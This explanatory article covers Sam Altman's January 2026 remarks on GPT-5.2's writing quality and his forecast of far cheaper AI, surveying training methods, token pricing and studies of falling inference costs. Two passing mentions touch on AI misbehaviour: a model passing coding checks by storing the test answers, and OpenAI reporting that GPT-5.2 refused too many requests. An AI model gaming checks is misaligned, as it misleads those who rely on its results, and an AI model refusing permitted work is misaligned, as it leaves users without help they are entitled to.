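# Sam Altman's January 2026 statements on GPT-5.2's writing and on models 100 times cheaper

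## Background: how a language model is trained, and how its use is priced

On 26 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a meeting of developers that the company had done a poor job on the writing quality of its language model GPT-5.2, as Search Engine Journal reported in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had released the model about six weeks earlier. Altman also forecast at the meeting that intelligence at GPT-5.2's level would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027.

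A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces are called tokens, and an English token is about three quarters of a word. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produces its answers by repeating this step for each token.

### Pretraining

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training begins with random parameters. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which developers feed the model a very large body of text and have it predict each next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is". Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the conventions of many kinds of prose.

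The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions usefully. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a base model "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". Nathan Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

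Pretraining takes up most of the training time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for GPT-5.2, lists the kinds of data used to train the model but not the amounts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training an open model with 32 billion parameters at the Allen Institute for AI. The initial pretraining phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. At $2 per processor-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research that produced the training method, and OpenAI's models are probably much larger. Still, the proportions suggest why a developer can revise a model's skills and behavior more often than it rebuilds the base.

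### Post-training

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. One is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses. It learns the form of an answer, so it responds to a question about the president in 2006 with a name and a full stop.

Preference tuning uses human judgement. Suppose a tenant asks a model for a message to the landlord about a broken boiler. One answer opens with "I am writing to formally notify you of a heating-related deficiency", and the other with "The boiler stopped working last night. Could you send someone today?" Most people would rank the plainer answer higher, but nobody could write a program to prove that it is better.

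Developers collect many such rankings. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, they use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward answers with higher scores. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to the version from before this training.

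When OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, people preferred the resulting models to much larger base models on instruction-following tasks. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, so it is an obvious place to look for the cause when a model's prose changes. The training signal is rough, though. A ranking records which answer someone preferred but may not record by how much, and a reward model only approximates the raters' preferences.

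A verifiable reward avoids that approximation. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A program checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. For example, the model might be asked to write a short program that decides whether a given year is a leap year. The checker runs the model's program on 2024, 2000 and 1900. A program that only tests whether the year is divisible by four gets 2024 and 2000 right but fails on 1900, which was not a leap year, so its reward is zero. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass the check.

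*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where such checking works, including mathematics, code, formal logic and games with a winner. The reward takes little compute and doesn't depend on human taste, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong, for instance by storing the answers for the three years above. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an almost correct attempt earns as little reward as a hopeless one. Creative writing has no checker. The method also can't create a skill from nothing, because it only strengthens attempts that the model already makes.

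Developers combine these methods in different proportions. According to *What Broke & Why*, teams that train for reasoning and agent work (long tasks in which the model uses tools) often skip preference tuning. OpenAI has not published details of how it divided its effort for GPT-5.2.

### Version numbers and reasoning models

OpenAI numbers its models by generation. When it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that the decimal marked meaningful improvements within the GPT-5 generation and that later upgrades would be numbered the same way. GPT-5.2 came a month later. Outsiders cannot tell from the number whether OpenAI pretrained a new base model or changed only the post-training, and a higher number does not guarantee that every skill has improved. When a new version is worse at a skill than the one before it, the decline is called a regression.

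From June 2026, OpenAI's model names also include a tier. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that, starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI sells each generation in tiers: Sol is the most capable, Terra the middle one and Luna the cheapest.

GPT-5.2 came in three forms. Instant answers quickly and suits everyday questions. Thinking works through a problem at length in internal text before it answers, and Pro takes longer still. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this by reinforcement learning, and says they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The forms overlap, because Instant has been able to reason automatically about harder questions since GPT-5.1. A setting called Auto picks a model for each query.

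Ettinger and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models, "Think" and "Instruct", from the same base, and tuned Instruct to give shorter, more direct responses without a reasoning stage. OpenAI has not said whether Instant and Thinking are related in this way.

Developers who use GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) can set how hard the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page lists five levels, from "none", the default, to "xhigh". OpenAI used the highest level available for most of the test results in its launch announcement. The name "GPT-5.2" therefore covers both a fast model that does not reason and a slow one that reasons at length, and the quality and price of an answer depend on the level used.

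### Tokens and the bill

ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Developers pay by the token, at one rate for input (the text they send) and a higher rate for output (the text the model produces). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists the model at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, 40% more than GPT-5.1, which cost $1.25 and $10. Input that the system can reuse from an earlier request gets a 90% discount.

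OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The visible words are often the smaller part of the bill, however, because models also produce reasoning tokens while working through a problem. OpenAI charges for these as output, even though the customer never sees them. A model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. The guide includes a sample record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were used for reasoning and 162 for the answer.

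To see the effect on a bill, suppose a developer sends GPT-5.2 the same 200-token question (about 150 words) twice, once with reasoning switched off and once at a setting where the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before answering. Both answers are 500 tokens long.

| | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 200 tokens at $1.75 per million | $0.00035 | $0.00035 |
| Reasoning, at $14 per million | $0 | $0.07000 |
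| Answer, 500 tokens at $14 per million | $0.00700 | $0.00700 |
| Total | $0.00735 | $0.07735 |

The second bill is more than ten times the first, though the answer is the same length and the list price is the same. A company that asked a million such questions a month would pay $7,350 a month in the first case and $77,350 in the second.

Whether the reasoning is worth its price depends on how often each answer is right. Cost per task is the total cost of finishing one piece of work, including failed attempts. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the developer repeats it until it succeeds, the average cost is *c*/*p*. Suppose the quick answer is right half the time and the reasoned one 90% of the time. A correct answer then costs about 1.5 cents without reasoning and 8.6 cents with it. But someone has to check the answers, and if each check takes 50 cents' worth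 of an employee's time, the totals become $1.01 without reasoning and $0.64 with it, which makes the reasoned answer cheaper.

OpenAI makes the same argument in general terms in *Building abundant intelligence*, which says the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", including time, retries, oversight and errors. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it sells expensive models, but the argument holds for anyone who has to pay for checking. This measure also explains how OpenAI could raise the list price with GPT-5.2 while reporting that a given level of quality had become cheaper. OpenAI said that on several tests of agent work, the new model needed so many fewer tokens that the total cost fell.

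### Price at constant ability

List prices apply to named models, and the names keep changing. To tell whether a given level of intelligence is getting cheaper, one has to track the price at constant ability, which is the lowest price, at each date, of any model that reaches a set score on the same test.

The price of a given level of performance can fall while the price of the newest model rises. For example, the best model on the market might score 70 out of 100 on some test and cost $10 per million output tokens. A year later, its maker might release Alder, which scores 90 and costs $20, and Birch, a small model that scores 70 and costs $1. A customer who always buys the best model would then pay twice as much per token, while a customer content with a score of 70 would pay a tenth of the old price.

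OpenAI's prices have moved in both directions. GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input and $30 for output, and in June 2026 the company offered GPT-5.6 Terra, which it described as competitive with GPT-5.5, at half the price. "Competitive" is the seller's description and a looser standard than a fixed score on a fixed test. The top of the range became more expensive. After GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed it at $10 and $50, while GPT-5.2 stayed at $1.75 and $14. The same page listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20, a fifth of its June price. Luna's price is evidence of what GPT-5.2-level ability costs only if Luna matches GPT-5.2 on the test in question.

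How much cheaper models appear to have become depends heavily on the test used and on whether list prices or total costs are compared. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, up from 87% for a preview of its o3 model a year earlier, and that the cost of achieving such a score had fallen by a factor of about 390. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro had one of OpenAI's highest list prices, at $21 per million tokens for input and $168 for output. The reduction was in the total cost of solving the puzzles, and it may not carry over to other work.

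Altman's factor of 100 can apply to the price per token or to the cost of an answer. A hundredth of GPT-5.2's list price is 1.75 cents per million input tokens and 14 cents per million output tokens. At those rates, the question with 5,000 tokens of reasoning would cost less than a tenth of a cent. A model that needed a tenth of the output tokens for an equally good answer could be priced at $1.40 per million output tokens, and the customer would pay practically the same amount.

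## How fast prices had been falling before the forecast

In *Three Observations*, a blog post of 9 February 2025, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". That is close to the yearly rate that his January 2026 forecast implies. For comparison, the post cites Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, at a factor of two every 18 months, or about 1.6 every 12 months.

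The post's one example is a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Prices compiled by the research group Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) show a much smaller fall between those models. Epoch AI averages three parts input price with one part output price, which gives $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 at its release and $7.50 for GPT-4o, a fivefold fall. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from July 2024, cost $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4, so Altman probably meant that one.

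A fivefold fall in 14 months is about fourfold a year, while a 144-fold fall in 16 months is about 40-fold a year, so neither matches a tenfold yearly fall. GPT-4o mini also matched GPT-4 only on some tests. In Epoch AI's data, it scores higher than GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions but falls short of GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the tenfold figure in November 2024, before Altman did. It based the figure on the cheapest models at two levels of MMLU performance. The firm admitted that its method was "far from perfect", since developers can train a model on the test.

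### Epoch AI's price series

Epoch AI's study, from March 2025, covered more tests and described its method in full. The researchers picked a test and a score, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model. For GPT-4's score on GPQA, that left six:

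| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

ln P = a − b·t,

where P is the price and t the date in years. A constant slope b means that the price falls by the same factor, e^b, every year. For this series the factor is 40.

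The fitted line doesn't show how very unevenly the price fell. Almost the whole fall happened in the six months from November 2023 to May 2024, and the price hardly moved for the next seven months. Using only the first and last prices gives a fall of about 27 times a year. The fitted line gives 40 because it starts above GPT-4's real price, at $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08. The score is also a low threshold, since GPQA questions offer four possible answers and random guessing would get about 25%.

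Epoch AI repeated the procedure for other scores on GPQA and for scores on five more tests: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The researchers used only 36 distinct price observations for all of these trends, and accepted trends with as few as four.

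The fastest falls all began after January 2024. When the researchers left out prices from before then, the median rate of decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year. They took this as a sign that the decline had recently sped up, but wrote that it was "less clear" that the fastest falls would "persist". At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarized the result more cautiously, as falls of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

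The study left out reasoning models, which is a large gap when applying it to a forecast about GPT-5.2. It excluded them because they use so many more tokens that comparing token prices would be misleading. For the remaining models, the researchers also calculated what each test had cost to run, and these costs fell at similar rates to the token prices. Where the two rates differed most, the cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and the token price by a factor of 400.

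### The cost of a whole test

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included reasoning models by calculating the price of whole test runs. They published the paper on 28 November 2025, two months before Altman spoke, and revised it in March 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues took prices from the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. They collected the lowest price on offer for each model at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI publishes the number of tokens each model used on a test, and multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of the run.

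They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a set of practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. They then removed every model for which an earlier one was both cheaper and better, since a customer watching costs would not choose it. With the remaining models they estimated

ln(cost_it) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score_i) + β₂ · t + ε_it.

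Here i is the model, t is the date in years and ε is the error term. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time.

The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. If two models score equally and one comes out a year later, the equation predicts that the later one will cost e^β₂ times as much. For GPQA, β₂ is about −1.67 and e^−1.67 is about 0.19, so the cost fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year.

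| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The result for software is very uncertain, and its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean a rise in cost. When the researchers included models that a cheaper and better one had already overtaken, the factors dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

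The averages also combine different rates of decline for high and low scores. The cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest. Epoch AI had also found faster declines at higher levels of performance.

### Hardware, competition and better algorithms

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept smaller profits, or because a model needs less computation to do the same work. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to separate these causes. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. If that is right, the falling price of these models mostly reflects better technology.

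For GPQA, the cost of a given score fell 4.6 times a year among open-weight models and 5.3 times among all models. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves a factor of about 1.15 for shrinking profit margins. The researchers took the price of hardware from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, a fall of 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which they attribute to better algorithms. The three factors multiply back to the total:

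3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3.

For the mathematics problems, the algorithmic factor is nearly the same, at 3.3, but the competition factor is about 2.5. The algorithmic factor covers everything the other two leave out, including better training data and new model designs. The estimate also depends on open-weight models improving at about the same pace as the rest of the market. The researchers think they do, with a delay of a few months to a year.

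The part of a price fall that comes from competition can't be extrapolated indefinitely, because sellers can cut their margins only until prices reach cost.

### The best models had not become cheaper to run

In the same paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test had risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though token prices had mostly fallen. To explain this, they give a hypothetical example in which the price of computation falls to a tenth but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much computation, so running the record-holding model costs 10 times as much as before. Their sample is small, with seven record holders for GPQA and five for each of the other tests.

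They also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. On GPQA, scores improved roughly half as fast when they held the cost of a run fixed. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. Spending on tests in general had not fallen, and some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

### Prices by tier of model

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the largest total fall in prices. Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University published the paper in March 2026, after Altman's forecast, but most of its 62 price records date from before the forecast. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell by a factor of 600 over that period, an average factor of about 4 per year.

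In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 scores 44% on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 88%. A buyer in 2025 paid far less for a much better model, so the factor of 600 does not measure how far the price fell at either level of ability.

Du also divides models into three tiers by price and estimates how long the typical price in each tier takes to halve. The estimates are 1.10 years for economy models (below $0.50 per million input tokens), 1.55 years for the middle tier (up to $5) and 3.59 years for flagship models (above $5). At these rates, prices fall by factors of about 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 a year, far more slowly than in the other studies.

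The main reason is that the tiers are defined by price. If a company replaces a $0.40 model with a much better one at the same price, its customers get more for their money, but the price in the economy tier does not change. When a flagship model's price drops below $5, the model leaves the flagship tier, and only expensive models remain there.

The curves also fit badly, accounting for 31% of the variation in log prices in the middle tier, 19% in the economy tier and 3% in the flagship tier. Du applies the price bands inconsistently. The middle tier's curve starts at about $61 in 2020, twelve times the tier's upper limit.

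Du also reports that the cost of a given level of quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, which would agree with Gundlach and colleagues. But this is weak support, because the quality scores are a rough composite and the paper's own productivity index rises only about ninefold over the same period.

The price records are more useful as evidence of competition. Du finds that the trend changed most sharply in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling a model at $0.14. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1.

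### Ord and Denain on the burden of running costs

Running costs may hold back progress if the best models get more expensive to run, even as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that they will. He starts from two graphs of AIME scores against computing power, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

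o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computing power to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by roughly half as many points as a tenfold increase in reasoning. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing power for training. Ord found a similar ratio in later models. By his estimate, o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it needed about a third of the tokens for the same score.

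Reinforcement learning was good value while developers spent little on it. Ord suggests that at first it added something like 1% to the cost of pretraining. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. He concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but reasoning tokens add a cost every time someone uses the model.

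In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for this effect in data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. He divided the cost of each task by the hours a person would need to do it. At its most economical, o3 cost about $40 an hour. It cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, which take a person an hour and a half and which o3 fails half the time. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

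Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He also warned that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, which could make the estimates several times too high. The hourly costs may also be overestimated because the budget that Ord divides by an hour and a half has to cover much longer tasks too, since METR works out a model's limit from its results on tasks of many lengths.

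Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), three weeks after Altman's forecast. He accepts that harder tasks need longer outputs and that the first model able to do them may be expensive to run, but argues that the expense doesn't last. All the models in Ord's comparison were the best available when they came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same ability became afterwards.

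In an example from Denain, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were roughly three times as expensive, so a study of token prices alone would have shown an increase. But the cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five a year.

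Based on all the evidence, Denain estimates "very roughly" that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first becomes able to do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

He also doubts Ord's factor of 10,000, because it comes from the slopes of a few graphs and because companies have probably learned to use reinforcement learning more efficiently since o1. He acknowledges several weaknesses in his own estimate too. Very small models may never be good at general agent work, which would limit how far prices can fall. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other uses, so the measured price falls may be too large. In a footnote he adds that Epoch AI's 2025 price study "isn't ideal evidence", since it excluded reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to training aimed at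 the tests.

Denain's argument holds for customers who need only a fixed level of ability, and Ord's holds for those who always move on to the hardest task a model can do. Altman's forecast is about a fixed level of ability, so Ord's argument doesn't count directly against it.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Changing only the test and score can change the estimated rate of price decline many times over. The yearly rates below are calculated from the first and last points of Epoch AI's fitted lines.

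| Score to match | Test | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 86% | MMLU | March 2023 to February 2025 | about 16 times |
| GPT-4, 33% | GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | about 40 times |
| GPT-4, rating of 1,186 | Chatbot Arena | March 2023 to October 2024 | nearly 80 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 50% | GPQA Diamond | November 2023 to December 2024 | about 47 times |
| GPT-4o, 53% | GPQA Diamond | May to December 2024 | about 900 times |

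The first three rows all concern GPT-4 but differ by a factor of five depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Erol and colleagues in which the rate also varied by test. The cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and by a factor of 3.2 a year on another.

The last two rows use the same test, with scores only three percentage points apart. Both series end with Phi 4 at $0.12, but the 50% series starts at $15 and covers 13 months, while the 53% series starts at $7.50 and covers seven. The price in the 53% series fell by a factor of about 62 over those seven months, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending that trend to a full year.

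Phi 4 scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, it would have missed the threshold, and the cheapest qualifying model in mid-December would have cost $2.19. Epoch AI's own GPQA scores differed from those of Artificial Analysis by 2.9 points on average, so an error of typical size could have removed the study's most dramatic result.

The period studied also affects the estimates, though it is harder to say how. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their estimates are lower partly because they start in April 2024 and miss the unusual early years of the market. But Epoch AI found that prices fell fastest after January 2024. Both can be true only if the decline slowed during 2025, or if the estimates differ mostly because the two groups measured it differently.

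Differences in measurement probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Epoch AI tracked the price per token and left out reasoning models, while Gundlach and colleagues counted every token a model used and had several times as many models for each test. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, so the cost of a finished task is the better guide to Altman's forecast, which favors a rate of 5 to 10 times a year. The fall could be faster for a model as capable as GPT-5.2, given the factor of 31 in the highest band of GPQA scores. But the price data for such high scores cover only a short period, and Epoch AI's most extreme rates also came from short periods.

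## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.2: how the complaint about writing arose

According to Search Engine Journal, someone at the January meeting asked Altman about feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and ended developers' access to it less than five months later. Altman's price forecast uses GPT-5.2, not GPT-4.5, as its baseline.

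### GPT-4.5 and its reputation

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview", at first only for developers and subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The company was then training reasoning models such as o1 while also scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on pretraining and answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's "largest and best model for chat yet", the product of more computing power, more data and design changes.

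Many of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4.5 concerned how it communicated. The company wrote that talking to it "feels more natural" and that it was good at noticing hints and unstated expectations and at helping with writing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they are having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with four sentences of sympathy and asks whether the user would like to talk about it or needs a distraction. The answer OpenAI printed for comparison is a numbered list of six recommendations, including a study plan.

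OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category.

From its release, GPT-4.5 trailed o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on tests with checkable answers. It solved 36.7% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition, while o3-mini solved 87.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% and o3-mini scored 61.0%. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

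GPT-4.5, which users remembered for its prose, was also expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared this with $15 and $60 for o1 and $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. At GPT-4.5's prices, a 200-token question with a 500-token answer cost 9 cents. The same exchange later cost 0.7 cents with GPT-5.2 without reasoning, and 7.7 cents with 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

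### The withdrawal

When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep the model in the API because it took so much computing power to run. Within seven weeks, OpenAI had decided to remove it. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025, announced that GPT-4.5 would be switched off for developers on 14 July and offered GPT-4.1 instead, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI also promised to carry GPT-4.5's "creativity, writing quality, humor, and nuance" into later API models, so it knew eight months before GPT-5.2 what its customers valued in GPT-4.5.

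GPT-4.1 was much better at code, scoring 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. But by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 scored higher on several tests of following instructions. It beat GPT-4.1 by 54.0% to 49.1% on the hard part of an internal test, and by 43.8% to 38.3% on MultiChallenge, which checks whether a model properly uses earlier messages in a conversation. None of the published tests measured the quality of prose.

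The withdrawal of GPT-4.5 upset many developers. VentureBeat (2025) quoted a software company's co-founder, who used the model every day and called the decision "tragic". In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several people offered to pay more. One used the model to teach young people because it could mark their physics and mathematics fairly and still sound encouraging. Another wrote, "I don't need 'better' coding, I need better zero shot understanding", meaning a grasp of what the user wants without examples. One admirer, who thought it the best model on the internet, still joked that it overused the word "explicitly".

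People who post in a thread about a model's removal are likely to be its keenest users. Blind votes on LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, suggest that the wider public liked GPT-4.5 too and that its reputation wasn't only nostalgia. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025, GPT-4.5 shared first place for text with three newer models from Google and Anthropic. Its rating was 1,441, based on 14,644 votes, and the highest was 1,451. These votes cover every kind of question, so they don't measure prose separately.

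### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1: complaints about tone

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4.5, according to release notes quoted the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

Most of the anger was about GPT-4o, which had been the default model and had become an emotional attachment for some users. OpenAI spent the following week restoring access to earlier models. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman told reporters. He made a similar admission in January 2026, but this earlier one concerned the abrupt removal of models people liked, not the quality of GPT-5's text.

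Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at creative writing, but a user in the GPT-4.5 forum thread wrote that GPT-5 could not replace the older model, "particularly for text creation". Neither Platformer nor the user described a test.

In November, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 as "a smarter, more conversational ChatGPT" and gave its Instant version a warmer tone. That answered part of the criticism, but tone is different from readability, and a friendly answer can still be badly organised. Many of the complaints about GPT-5.2 mix the two.

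### The "code red" and the launch of GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and its results alarmed OpenAI. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red", according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. He told employees to postpone plans for ads in ChatGPT and concentrate on improving the models. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic. Fortune reported that Anthropic's Claude was especially popular with businesses for coding and that, by some figures, Anthropic had a larger share of that market than OpenAI.

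GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, on 11 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, denied that the code red was the reason for the timing and said OpenAI had been developing the model for many months. Customers had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (December 2025), mentions one tester who had access from 25 November. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

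If these dates are right, the code red can't explain GPT-5.2's strong focus on technical work, which OpenAI must have chosen earlier. Aidan Clark, the company's vice president for training research, would not tell Fortune which methods OpenAI had used, but he said it had made improvements throughout, including in pretraining.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 as its "most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work". The launch announcement lists spreadsheets, presentations, code, images, long documents, tool use and complex projects. The customers it cites praised the model's reasoning, coding and data analysis. It mentions writing only in passing, for example by including "technical writing" among the improvements to GPT-5.2 Instant. The detailed results fall into eight categories, from coding to abstract reasoning, none of which covers writing. The only problem OpenAI named in ChatGPT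 was that the model refused too many requests.

OpenAI gave the most prominence to GDPval, its own test of professional work. Expert judges compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent-care clinic. GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons, including 49.8% that it won outright. GPT-5 had won or tied 38.8%, and Fortune gives 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

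Mowshowitz quotes one sceptic of GDPval, Adam Karvonen, who thought Claude Opus "completely awful" at the manufacturing tasks he gave it, although the test rated it close to human level in that field. GDPval is also a weak measure of prose, because judges rate a whole piece of work and a well-built spreadsheet can make up for stiff sentences. OpenAI ran the test at the highest reasoning level in ChatGPT Pro, a setting most users never saw.

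Artificial Analysis found a smaller lead. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.2 scored 73 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. That tied it with Gemini 3 Pro, three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Running the whole index cost $1,294 with GPT-5.2, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro and $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5.

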